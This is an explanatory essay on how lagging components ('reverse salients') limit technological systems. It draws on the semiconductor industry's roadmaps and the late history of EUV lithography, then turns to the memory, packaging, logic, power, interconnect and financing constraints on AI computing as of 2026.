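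Problems that engineers consider solved also need rechecking as the rest of the system advances. Carr's blog Rough Type gives refrigeration as an example.

### Why the diagnosis can be wrong

Whether a component is a reverse salient depends on the goal. In the Amdahl example, the part that doesn't improve is a serious obstacle for someone who wants the same answer sooner. It hardly matters to someone who would rather solve a larger problem in the same running time, provided that part doesn't grow with the problem, because they can now do 100 times as much of the other work in the time it used to take. The computer scientist John Gustafson made this argument against Amdahl's pessimism in 1988.

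Goals may also reflect what people are good at. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie identified the gyroscope as a reverse salient in ballistic missile development because the aim was greater accuracy. According to Hughes, MacKenzie found that Charles Stark Draper's laboratory pursued accuracy partly because its experience suited it to that problem. Other laboratories and manufacturers, working with government agencies, gave more weight to reliability and cost, so they would have identified different lagging components in the same missile.

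People who agree that something is wrong may still disagree about what the problem is. Lecture slides for TU Delft's *Systems Approach* (2010) describe a reverse salient as a "vaguely defined set of nuisances" that people may interpret differently, and give traffic congestion as an example. A road engineer might define the problem as a shortage of lanes, and a bus company might define it as too many cars.

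A planner who measures only hardware may miss the cause of a bottleneck. In the early twentieth century, London's electricity supply was far behind Chicago's. Greater London had 65 electrical utilities and 70 generating stations, with ten frequencies and 49 types of supply system among them. Electricity was expensive, and Londoners used little of it. Hughes traced the problem to a series of laws, starting in 1882, that kept electricity companies within the boundaries of local governments so that those governments could regulate them or buy them out. He found nothing wrong with British generators, engineers or physics, so comparing the efficiency of London's generators with Chicago's would not have revealed the cause.

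Other industries have had similar cases. Dedehayir cites a study that blamed the slow growth of mobile music in Japan and Korea on the institutions that managed copyright. Shields cites a dissertation as a skeptical view of Hughes's concept; it found that the main obstacles to electrifying the US Army were administrative. The Human Genome Project was short of people trained in both biology and computing, which a graph of sequencing costs would not have shown either.

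Reverse salients are also much easier to identify in hindsight. Around 1930, aircraft makers needed to reduce the drag from fixed wheels. John Northrop enclosed the wheels in streamlined metal covers, while other manufacturers tried to make retractable wheels, but the hydraulic systems leaked. The magazine strategy+business credits the O-ring, a small rubber seal that Niels Christensen invented in 1937, with stopping the leaks, which made retractable wheels practical and Northrop's covers obsolete. But the Boeing 247 of 1933 and the Douglas DC-3 of 1935 already had retractable wheels, so the O-ring can't have been the one missing part, though it may have made them more reliable.

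The concept can explain almost any failure in hindsight. In his 1987 essay, Hughes attributed the stalled growth of nuclear power to reverse salients that were hard to correct but, as Shields points out, didn't specify them. Histories of large systems may also mislead planners about how often such problems get solved. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018), in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, acknowledge that theories of these systems may overemphasize successful coordination and underemphasize conflict and failure. To guard against hindsight, a planner can write down in advance which component will limit the system, by what date, and what measurement would show the prediction was wrong.

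Substitution can make even a careful prediction wrong. The growth-rate formula assumes that the system will always need the slow input in the same proportion. If that input becomes scarce, its price will rise and designers will try to use less of it. In the earlier example, cutting the amount needed per unit of output by 10% a year would delay the limit from 7.6 years to 11.6. If designers find a complete replacement, as they did for the magnetic compass, the limit disappears, and so does most of the value of improving the old part. Before paying for a long program to improve a lagging component, a planner should find out who is trying to make it unnecessary.

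## How does the chip industry use its own trend to find what lags?

Making a chip takes hundreds of steps, and many companies supply the machines and materials. If one step falls behind, progress in the others may be wasted. Since 1992 the industry has guarded against this by publishing roadmaps, which set the performance each component must reach by each year. To write one, the industry assumes that Moore's law will hold and works out what every step must achieve to keep up. This applies the growth-rate comparison from the previous section to a whole industry.

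The effort began in the United States after its chipmakers lost their majority share of the world market to Japanese competitors in the mid-1980s. Congress and industry leaders responded by creating Sematech, a research consortium meant to improve manufacturing and keep shrinking components at the pace of Moore's law, according to *Government as Network Catalyst* (2019). The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American trade body, then coordinated national roadmaps in 1992, 1994 and 1997. *Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics* (2021) traces these roadmaps to a 1991 workshop held while Gordon Moore was the SIA's technology chair. Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998, making the roadmap international.

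### From one trend to many requirements

The 2001 edition, ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), explains the method in detail. More than half of the 839 experts who wrote it worked for chipmakers, and most of the rest for suppliers or research institutes. They proceeded roughly as follows:

1. A central committee set headline targets for up to 15 years ahead, based partly on keeping up the historical pace.
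2. Twelve working groups, each responsible for an area such as lithography or testing, derived what their own area would have to achieve for the industry to meet those targets.
3. The groups colored each entry white if manufacturers already had a solution and were refining it, yellow if they knew of one, and red if nobody knew a solution that would work in a factory.

The main target was the half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next in the densest part of a memory chip. Other requirements follow from it. For example, manufacturers build a chip in layers, and each layer must line up with the one below. Kahng's slides, *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002), list a half-pitch of 180 nanometers in 1999 with an alignment error of at most 65 nanometers, and a half-pitch of 35 nanometers in 2014 with an error of at most 15. The permitted error is always between about 35% and 43% of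 the half-pitch, so if the industry moves a half-pitch target a year earlier, the alignment target normally moves earlier too.

The committee set its targets from the top down because working groups tended to be cautious about their own areas. These are two of the headline rows from the 2001 edition, in nanometers:

| | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 | 2013 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-pitch of memory chips | 130 | 90 | 65 | 45 | 32 | 22 |
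| Gate length of processor transistors | 65 | 37 | 25 | 18 | 13 | 9 |

The half-pitch shrinks to about 0.7 times its size every three years, which halves the area of each component and so doubles density. The same document gives Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months, so larger chips and better design would have had to account for the rest of the growth.

These dates are early for a planner who wants to buy the chips. The roadmap counts a technology as in production once two companies are each making 10,000 parts a month with it, and many manufacturers adopt it years later.

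### The red brick wall

Engineers called the red entries the "red brick wall" because progress would stop there without a breakthrough. The 1999 edition warned that the industry could hit the wall by 2005, at a half-pitch of 100 nanometers. The 2001 edition moved the date up to 2003 because chipmakers now planned to reach 100 nanometers two years earlier, but several of the solutions they needed were still missing.

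Kahng's *Design-Process Integration and Shared Red Bricks* (2002) compares individual requirements in the two editions. The targets for half-pitch and alignment had moved earlier, while those for the insulation inside transistors and between wires had slipped. A target that slips while others move earlier is a useful sign of a lagging component, though the industry may also relax a target because it turns out not to matter.

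A red entry could mean that engineers expected to meet the target eventually but had little confidence in any current proposal. It could also mean that they expected never to meet it, because a workaround would make it irrelevant or because progress would end. The roadmap also warned that it would be "a serious mistake" to treat every number as certain to come true.

The targets were distorted in other ways too. According to Kahng, the chip industry might ask its suppliers for a capability a year early to be safe. Competitors also produced the roadmap jointly, which limited how accurate it could be.

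Knowing what lags doesn't ensure that anyone fixes it. Kahng argues that the companies making chip-design software already understood their main problems but had too few people and too little money to solve them. They employed fewer than 6,000 research and development engineers worldwide and spent only about $4 million a year on long-range research. Yet designing a chip routinely cost tens of millions of dollars, while the one-off costs of preparing to manufacture it were about $1 million.

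He proposed that the supplier industries "share" red bricks by finding which industry could remove each brick most cheaply. For instance, designers might make circuits that tolerate more variation, so that lithography could be less precise. This kind of trade is easy to miss when a roadmap gives each group its own targets.

### What became of the 2001 targets

The industry met some of the targets early and missed others by a wide margin:

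| Target in the 2001 edition | Planned date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Memory half-pitch of 22 nanometers | 2016 | Samsung was making memory at about 18 nanometers in 2016 |
| Processor gate length of 9 nanometers | 2016 | Intel's was about 20 nanometers |
| New insulating material in transistors | around 2005 | Intel introduced it in late 2007 |
| Transistors with a new shape, such as the FinFET | about 2007 | Intel began production in 2011 |
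| Processor clock speed about 18 times that of 2001 | 2016 | It roughly doubled |

Chipmakers needed the new insulation because the old layer had become less than 2 nanometers thick and leaked current. A material with a higher dielectric constant can do the same job in a thicker layer. The roadmap's contributors correctly identified this problem, but they expected low-power chips to need the material first. Intel instead introduced it in its fast processors.

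A target can become irrelevant, as the one for gate length did. In a FinFET, the gate wraps around three sides of a raised strip of silicon, which gives it better control over the current. Chipmakers could keep increasing density with gates more than twice as long as planned.

The clock-speed target was the worst failure, but Kahng reports that the same edition projected processors exceeding the power limit of their packages 25-fold by 2016. Extrapolating past clock speeds gave little sign of this heat problem, whereas comparing the speed targets with the power limits made it obvious. The roadmap's method was better at finding the obstacle than at setting a realistic date for the goal.

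### Thirteen years late: extreme-ultraviolet lithography

Lithography is the step that prints a circuit's pattern. A machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical, called a resist. The finest half-pitch it can print is

$$\text{half-pitch} = k_1 \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light and $NA$, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor $k_1$ depends on the mask, the resist and the method, and can't go below 0.25 in a single exposure.

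The Semiconductor Industry Association's *The National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (1997) listed affordable lithography at and below 100 nanometers as one of its grand challenges. One candidate was extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, compared with 193 nanometers for the light used in the best machines of the following years. In 1997 Intel and other chipmakers began paying American national laboratories to develop EUV. When the partners unveiled a full-scale prototype in 2001, they expected processors made with EUV in 2005 or 2006. Samsung began volume production with EUV in late 2018, and TSMC followed in 2019.

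The most persistent problem was the light source. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects about 70% of the light. After 11 reflections, only 2% is left, so the source must be extremely bright. The machines produce the light by hitting tiny drops of molten tin with a laser about 50,000 times a second. Chipmakers wanted about 250 watts, enough to process wafers at a reasonable cost. Sources produced around 10 watts in 2011, and the Dutch manufacturer ASML didn't demonstrate 250 until 2017.

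Meanwhile, the industry kept extending the 193-nanometer machines. Putting water between the lens and the wafer, known as immersion, raised the maximum numerical aperture from about 0.93 to 1.35. Chipmakers then split each dense pattern into two interleaved ones, which halved the smallest half-pitch. The formula gives the limit of each method at a $k_1$ of 0.25, and the 2001 targets give the date when that limit would have been reached:

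| Method | Finest half-pitch | When the 2001 schedule reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 193 nanometers, without water | 52 nanometers | 2009 |
| 193 nanometers, with water | 36 nanometers | 2012 |
| With water and double patterning | 18 nanometers | about 2018, if the trend continues |
| First production EUV machines | 10 nanometers | about 2022, if the trend continues |

Immersion and double patterning together delayed the need for EUV by about nine years, so EUV could be thirteen years late without stopping the trend. The close match between 2018 and EUV's actual arrival is partly luck, because memory makers were ahead of this schedule and had already begun splitting patterns into four. Each split adds processing steps and cost, so EUV's delay still made chips more expensive.

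A planner in 2001 who assumed that chipmakers would need EUV by 2006 would have been wrong about the trend, even with a correct list of EUV's problems. The industry was lagging in printing fine lines, and EUV was not the only way to print them.

### When does a new technology displace an old one?

*Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (Adner and Kapoor, 2016) examines ten new generations of lithography machines that went on sale between 1972 and 2009. At launch, each could print finer lines than the dominant technology, which chipmakers wanted, but only some became dominant within about three years. Others took far longer, and three never did.

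They explain the differences by looking at the other products a machine depends on. A lithography machine is of little use without suitable masks and resists, so it may perform much worse in a factory than its specifications suggest. The old technology may also keep improving, which raises the standard the new one has to beat.

To measure delays in masks and resists, Adner and Kapoor counted articles in the industry's leading trade journal about problems with them. They included articles published up to five years after each generation went on sale. The average was 4.6 articles, and they classed any generation above it as facing serious delays. They measured the old technology's progress by how much finer its lines became after its rival arrived. They also interviewed 32 industry experts. The time to displacement is the number of years from the new machine's first sale until its annual market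 share passed that of the old one:

| Masks and resists for the new technology | Old technology | New generations | Time to displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly ready | Little further improvement | Four, including 193-nanometer immersion | 3 years on average |
| Mostly ready | Kept improving | One, at 365 nanometers | 7 years |
| Delayed | Kept improving | Three, at 248, 193 and 157 nanometers | More than 11 years on average |
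| Delayed | Little further improvement | Two, using electron beams and X-rays | Never |

The 248-nanometer machines took eleven years. They needed a new kind of resist that would react to a small amount of energy, but only exactly where the light fell. The number of research articles about this resist peaked six years after the first machine was sold, then declined just as sales took off. Meanwhile, better masks had allowed the older 365-nanometer machines to print lines of 350 nanometers instead of 500.

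Electron beams and X-rays competed with an old technology that had little room left to improve. Adner and Kapoor predicted that a new technology in this position would take over suddenly once its masks and resists were ready. That didn't happen, because another generation that could reuse existing masks and resists arrived first and displaced the old machines within a few years.

The pattern is plausible, but ten cases are very few for a theory with four categories, one of which contains a single case. The measures also depend on the outcome, because a generation that struggles for years attracts more articles about its problems, and chipmakers have more reason to improve an old machine when its successor is late. A planner can't observe how far the old technology improves until afterward.

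Counting articles about masks and resists would also have missed EUV's worst problem, the light source, because it is part of the machine. A machine can print fine lines but still be too slow to be worth buying, and Adner and Kapoor acknowledge that electron-beam machines had this problem.

Their framework is most useful for ruling out early dates. Their example is hydrogen fuel cell cars. If a network of hydrogen stations will take decades to build, it hardly matters whether the fuel cell is ready in four years or eight. A planner who can't predict when the whole system will arrive may still know the earliest date its slowest part could be ready.

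### Did Moore's law predict progress or organize it?

If companies work harder whenever they are about to fall behind a forecast, the forecast may come true partly because people believe it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes Moore calling his law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy," since everyone in the industry knew that leaving the curve meant falling behind. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) reports that Carver Mead, who did several early studies of the law, thought it was really about human belief, because people work hard to bring about what they expect.

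The sociologist Donald MacKenzie made this argument about technological trends in general. Engineers and investors put effort into the lines of development they expect to succeed. The neglected alternatives don't improve, which seems to confirm that the chosen line was the natural one. Ethan Mollick, a management researcher, instead emphasized foreign competitors, arguing in a 2006 history of Moore's law that they played a critical part in maintaining its pace.

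The roadmaps give some direct evidence that the law organized the industry's work. In 1991 the industry expected 248-nanometer machines to reach their limit at lines of 250 nanometers, and 193-nanometer machines to take over in 1996. When problems with the resist delayed the new machines, the 1997 and 1999 roadmaps lowered the expected limit of the old ones to 150 and then 130 nanometers. According to Adner and Kapoor, these revisions signaled a collective decision to move research money to the old technology, which did reach 130 nanometers in 2001. Companies changed their plans to stay on the trend, whereas the late component should have slowed it if it had been only a forecast.

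The foreword to the 2001 edition says that it predicts the industry's main trends, but the introduction describes it as a challenge to work out what the industry must develop to stay on Moore's law.

Believing in a target wasn't enough to meet it, however. The industry shared a target for clock speed and missed it by a factor of about eight, and it shared an early date for EUV and missed it by thirteen years. No roadmap could have halved the fuel consumption of aircraft every two years. Chips are unusual because manufacturers can fit more parts into each one by making the parts smaller, and for decades they were far from the physical limits on doing so. Moore's law also held for more than 25 years before the first roadmap, although companies could have been working towards it informally.

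Some of the international roadmap's apparent accuracy comes from revising its forecasts. *A Universal Multi-Hierarchy Figure-of-Merit for On-Chip Computing and Communications* (2016) notes that the roadmap's predictions were adjusted several times to match the industry's actual pace. A planner checking the roadmap's record should use the numbers in an old edition, as in the table of 2001 targets, rather than the latest revision.

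Most fields have no such coordination. Farmer and Lafond found steady improvement in many of them, so a shared target isn't necessary for an exponential trend, but it may make one more regular. By their rule relating volatility to speed, a technology improving as fast as transistors should have a volatility of about 0.40, but the transistor's was 0.24. At 0.40, the standard error for the timing of a thousandfold fall in cost would rise from 2.8 years to about 4.6. Coordination may not explain the difference, especially since most of the transistor record predates the roadmaps. Even so, planners in other fields should not assume that their trends will be as reliable as the transistor's.

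A coordinated trend can also slow simply because companies stop believing in the target, so a planner should watch what they are committing to build as well as past costs.

### Why the international roadmap ended in 2016

The roadmap worked best when many companies needed the same machines at about the same time. In 2001, about twenty companies made the most advanced processors and similar chips. Most dropped out as factories became more expensive, and by 2016 only Intel, Samsung, TSMC and GlobalFoundries were left. These four could negotiate directly with suppliers, and sharing their plans would mainly have helped their few remaining rivals.

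In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy 23% of ASML between them and contribute €1.38 billion to its research, including its work on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. The three customers could now finance a lagging component themselves, without hundreds of experts agreeing on a public schedule.

Customers' needs had also diverged. Phone makers wanted chips that used little power, while other buyers wanted faster servers or cheap sensors, so a smaller half-pitch was no longer the obvious goal for everyone. The SIA withdrew, and the last edition of the international roadmap came out in 2016. It projected that after 2021 it would no longer be economical to shrink transistors, and that manufacturers would start stacking them instead.

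The engineering society IEEE now publishes a successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), which puts more emphasis on starting from applications and working out what devices they will need. It still uses the older method too, and *The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2022) includes a section on potential solutions. But GlobalFoundries stopped developing the most advanced chips in 2018, and the three companies still developing them keep much of their detailed planning private. Outsiders therefore get less warning of which components are falling behind than they did in 2001.

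## What is holding back AI computing now?

An AI data center needs processors, memory chips, packaging to join the two, fast links between processors, a lot of electricity, and the money to pay for it all. Without detailed public roadmaps, outsiders have to use sales figures, prices and construction records to work out which of these is lagging.

Demand seems to be running ahead of supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic couldn't add servers as fast as it gained customers, who ran into usage limits and outages. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) measures the gap in tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model reads and writes. The number of tokens processed has grown about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers. The number that the world's chips could produce with a model of fixed size has grown about 3.4-fold a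 year. At those rates, demand would catch up in 2.1 years even if capacity started out ten times larger. This estimate is rough, because outsiders don't know how large the models processing those tokens are, and because higher prices would reduce demand.

At the end of 2026, the scarcest input worldwide is probably high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory chips that sit next to an AI processor. At some American sites, the main constraint is electricity instead, and Chinese developers can't get enough advanced chips.

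### The memory wall

Processors have improved faster than memory for decades. In *Hitting the Memory Wall*, Wulf and McKee (1995) worked out when the gap would make faster processors useless. Their argument requires only that processors and memory both improve exponentially, at different rates.

A processor keeps data it has used recently in a cache, a small memory about as fast as the processor itself. Other data has to come from the main memory, or DRAM, which is slower. If a fraction $p$ of requests find their data in the cache, the average request takes

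$$t_{avg} = p\,t_c + (1-p)\,t_m$$

Here $t_c$ and $t_m$ are the times needed to reach the cache and the DRAM, counted in processor cycles. The first stays at one cycle, but the second rises whenever processors improve faster than DRAM. Wulf and McKee assumed that processors improved 80% a year and DRAM 7%, so $t_m$ grew by a factor of 1.80/1.07, or 68% a year. They started with a DRAM access that took four cycles and assumed that 1% of requests needed one:

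| Year | Cycles to reach DRAM | Average cycles per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4 | 1.0 |
| 2000 | 54 | 1.5 |
| 2005 | 730 | 8.3 |
| 2010 | 9,800 | 99 |

At least one instruction in five uses memory, so once the average memory request takes more than five cycles, memory alone determines how long a program takes. A faster processor then makes no difference. On these assumptions, computers would have reached this point around the end of 2003. Cutting the share of requests that go to DRAM from 1% to 0.2% would have delayed this by only about three years.

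Wulf and McKee called their own prediction "probably wrong too," because every earlier forecast that computers would stop getting faster had failed, and the date did turn out to be wrong. HPCwire's *Up Against the Memory Wall* (2008) credits larger and more sophisticated caches, but this can't be the whole explanation, since Wulf and McKee had already assumed a cache that missed only on data the program had never used before. TU Wien's *The Memory Wall Fallacy* identifies the fixed miss rate as the main mistake. As a program keeps working on the same data, first-time requests become a smaller share of the total. Clock speeds also stalled after 2004, which slowed the growth of the gap between processor and memory speeds.

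Language models have made the problem serious again because they reuse data poorly when generating text. They produce one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to read the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) from memory again. In *AI and Memory Wall*, Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) compared two models of similar size on the same processor: BERT-Base, which processes a whole text at once, and GPT-2, which generates text token by token. Both needed about the same amount of arithmetic, but GPT-2 took much longer because it moved far more data.

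Gholami and colleagues also updated the growth rates. Over 20 years, the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth, the amount of data memory can deliver each second, grew 1.6-fold every two years. Over the whole period, arithmetic speed rose about 60,000-fold and bandwidth about 100-fold. At these rates, the ratio of arithmetic speed to bandwidth doubles every 2.2 years.

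Epoch AI's calculation for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, shows how far memory speed has fallen behind arithmetic speed. At four bits each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can read 576 terabytes a second, so it needs 0.87 milliseconds to read all the weights. Writing 1,000 tokens for a single user would take 868 milliseconds of reading and less than one millisecond of arithmetic.

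Providers avoid most of this waste by serving many users at once, because one read of the weights can serve them all. Epoch AI estimates that for requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, memory bandwidth remains the limit until about 870 people are using the rack at the same time.

Across all the AI chips in use, memory bandwidth has recently grown faster than arithmetic speed, partly because designers have put more and faster memory on each chip. Epoch AI finds that bandwidth is growing 4.1-fold a year and arithmetic 3.4-fold. But from Nvidia's A100 to its B200, arithmetic speed rose about sevenfold and memory bandwidth about fourfold, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

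### Memory chips, packaging and logic

Putting more memory on each chip eased the bandwidth problem but made memory scarce. AI chip designers used nearly all the high-bandwidth memory produced in the second half of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*. All three major suppliers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at the Korean supplier SK Hynix and for the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines those lines need.

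The shortage has also affected ordinary memory, because manufacturers can switch production from DRAM to HBM. Alderson reports in *Is the AI compute crunch here?* that the price of one kind of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. He expects little relief until new factories open in large numbers in 2028.

Packaging is the step that joins processors to their memory. TSMC's version, CoWoS, mounts both on a shared piece of silicon that carries thousands of fine connections between them. Industry analyst Handel Jones estimated that CoWoS output was about 30% short of demand, according to a press report quoted in Parekh's newsletter *AI*. TSMC does about 95% of all advanced packaging, according to the same report, so customers have few alternatives.

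Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Its 2024 forecast, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, projects that each year's chips will be 44% faster than the previous year's. To keep capacity growing 3.3-fold a year, manufacturers would need to make about 2.3 times as many chips each year as the year before. The paper projects that packaging will grow only 1.3- to 2-fold a year, and it cites one estimate of 45% a year for HBM production. If those rates are right, total capacity can't keep growing as fast as it has.

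Growth in AI computing may already be slowing. The computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. The signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Logic wafers, the silicon discs on which manufacturers make processors, have been less scarce. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Most of the rest went into products such as phones and laptops, and AI companies can outbid the makers of those products.

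That reserve won't last long. If AI's use of logic wafers grows 2.3-fold a year and total supply grows 12% a year, in the middle of the 2024 forecast's range, AI would need the entire supply in about three years. If AI's use instead grows 74% a year, about what the recent sales growth implies, this would take nearly five years. Logic could therefore become the main limit between 2028 and 2030. New factories take several years to build, and TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

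### Electricity and grid connections

The electricity needed to train a leading AI model has more than doubled every year, according to Epoch AI. Individual sites have kept up so far. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year.

Developers can build a working data center on empty land in under two years, but expanding the grid takes much longer. According to the 2024 forecast, new power plants in the United States waited an average of five years for a grid connection, transmission lines typically took about ten years to complete, and transformers could take up to two years to arrive.

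The country has enough generating capacity overall. It had about 1,200 gigawatts in 2024, and the forecast's largest training run for 2030 would need about 6. The difficulty is getting those 6 gigawatts to one place within two years.

### Links between chips

Training a large model involves thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. In the data from Gholami and colleagues, the bandwidth of links between chips grew even more slowly than memory bandwidth, rising only 1.4-fold every two years, or about 30-fold over 20 years.

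Nvidia has responded partly by using fast links to join more chips, from eight in its older servers to 72 in its current racks. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced a measure of hardware performance that accounts for memory and communication between chips. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Chip designers have evidently been working on memory and communication, which had lagged.

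### Money

Anthropic's spending on computing is quadrupling every year and OpenAI's is tripling, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

The largest cloud companies, which build most of the data centers, can't increase their spending that quickly. Their capital spending quadrupled between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and mid-2026, growing about 55% a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to draw on savings or raise outside money.

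So far, lenders have been willing to finance AI computing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centers and chips, much of it arranged before the company's revenue rose sharply in 2026. Google and the chip designer Broadcom, which both profit from the chips, promised to cover part of the losses if the payments stop. Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest Broadcom-backed part of the chip debt, but 8.5% on a part that Broadcom didn't back and that would be repaid last.

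### Demand and supply compared

This table compares the growth rates. For memory chips, packaging and logic, the growth needed is the rate that would keep total AI computing growing 3.3-fold a year.

| Input | Yearly growth needed | Yearly growth in supply | Time needed to add more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth, all AI chips | 3.4 times, to match arithmetic | 4.1 times | One or two years, with new chips |
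| High-bandwidth memory chips | 2.3 times | About 1.45 times | Two years or more, with many new factories due in 2028 |
| Advanced packaging | 2.3 times | 1.3 to 2 times | One or two years |
| Advanced logic wafers | 2.3 times for AI, which used 12% in 2025 | 1.05 to 1.2 times | Several years for a new factory |
| Electric power at the largest site | More than 2 times | 2.3 times | Under two years for the site, five to ten for the grid |
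| Links between chips | 1.7 times, to match each chip's arithmetic | 1.2 times | One or two years, with new chips |
| Money | 3 to 4 times, for the leading AI companies | About 1.55 times, for cloud companies | Less than a year for a large loan |

The growth rates cover different periods. The rates for memory chip, packaging and logic supply are projections from 2024, and the rate for links is a 20-year average that leaves out the latest racks. Growth rates alone also don't show which input runs out first. Logic supply grows more slowly than HBM supply, but in 2025 AI companies were already using nearly all the HBM and only an eighth of the logic.

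### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast for 2030

In 2024, the computing used to train AI models was growing about fourfold a year, and the largest training runs used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. At that rate, the largest runs would use 2 × 10²⁹ operations in 2030. Epoch AI asked whether any physical limit would prevent this.

It considered power, chip production, training data and delays inside the computer. For power and chips, it projected the total supply in 2030, estimated the share one company could use for a single training run, and converted that share into a number of operations, assuming a run would last between two and nine months. It gave each uncertain number a range, drew thousands of random combinations of values, and took the lowest of the four limits in each.

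| Constraint | Largest training run possible in 2030, in operations | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | One company can use 2 to 45 gigawatts across several sites |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | One company can use the equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100 chips |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | Images and video can supplement text |
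| Delays inside the computer | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | Developers can process more data at once as models grow |

Epoch AI concluded that 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be possible, so the trend could continue until 2030. It expected power to be the first limit, followed by chips. It didn't try to predict whether companies would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

The overall trend has roughly held. Grok 4's training run in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, was nearly three times the size that fourfold yearly growth implied for that date. Epoch AI hasn't identified a larger run, but developers now disclose so little that this is weak evidence of a slowdown. If no larger run has taken place by the end of 2026, training computing would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year from then to reach the 2030 figure.

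*Power.* The forecast was that a single campus would reach 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has already reached about 1.1 gigawatts. If the record for a single site keeps doubling every ten months, it will pass 5 gigawatts in less than two years, so the forecast was probably too low for individual sites. In April 2025 Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would draw 9 gigawatts, as reported in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. A later white paper by Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI gave a range of 4 to 16 gigawatts.

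*Chips.* The forecast correctly identified packaging and HBM as the parts of chip production most likely to cause trouble. It projected that the number of AI chips would grow 30% to 100% a year. With each chip also getting 44% faster a year, the computing capacity sold would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold annually. It has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, well inside that range.

Data is still untested as a bottleneck. Epoch AI estimated that web text would be enough for training runs of up to 8 × 10²⁸ operations, about 160 times the size of Grok 4's. Model-generated text might extend the supply, but Epoch AI left it out of the forecast because the evidence was mixed. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, predicts that natural text will run out around 2029.

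A model processes each batch of data in a fixed sequence of steps, so delays in those steps set a minimum time for a training run, even with unlimited chips. Epoch AI became more pessimistic about this within months. Its *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024) found that moving data between chips would start to limit training beyond 2 × 10²⁸ operations, a tenth of the size in the forecast. If training runs grow fourfold a year from Grok 4, they would reach that point in early 2028. Larger batches could raise the limit, as could racks that join 72 chips instead of the groups of eight that the forecast assumed.

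The forecast also assumed that companies could use about 80% of their computing for training. If serving customers leaves only half for training, the largest possible run shrinks by a factor of 1.6, which is a delay of only four months at fourfold annual growth.

### Power, chips or capital?

Well-informed people disagree about which input matters most. A course page from Stanford names energy, because its supply grows only 15% a year. In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his problem was a shortage of powered buildings rather than chips.

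The chip analyst Dylan Patel argues that logic and memory will be the limits by 2030 and that power in the United States "will not be a problem," according to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, an unofficial summary of his views. He expects gas plants, restarted nuclear reactors and grid upgrades to add 20 gigawatts a year. The Information instead identifies capital as the limit. It cites an estimate of up to $50 billion for each gigawatt of AI data centers and a projected demand of 156 gigawatts by 2030, which together imply about $7 trillion of investment.

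The argument from energy's slow growth is weak, because AI uses only a small share of all electricity, just as it uses only a small share of advanced logic. Nadella's evidence is much better. If power is the limit, finished chips will sit in warehouses because there is nowhere to run them, whereas a chip shortage will leave empty racks in data centers with working grid connections. A planner could also watch prices. A shortage of power should raise rents for sites with a grid connection, while a shortage of memory should raise memory prices and increase suppliers' order backlogs. A shortage of capital would show up as higher interest rates and canceled projects, even where equipment was available.

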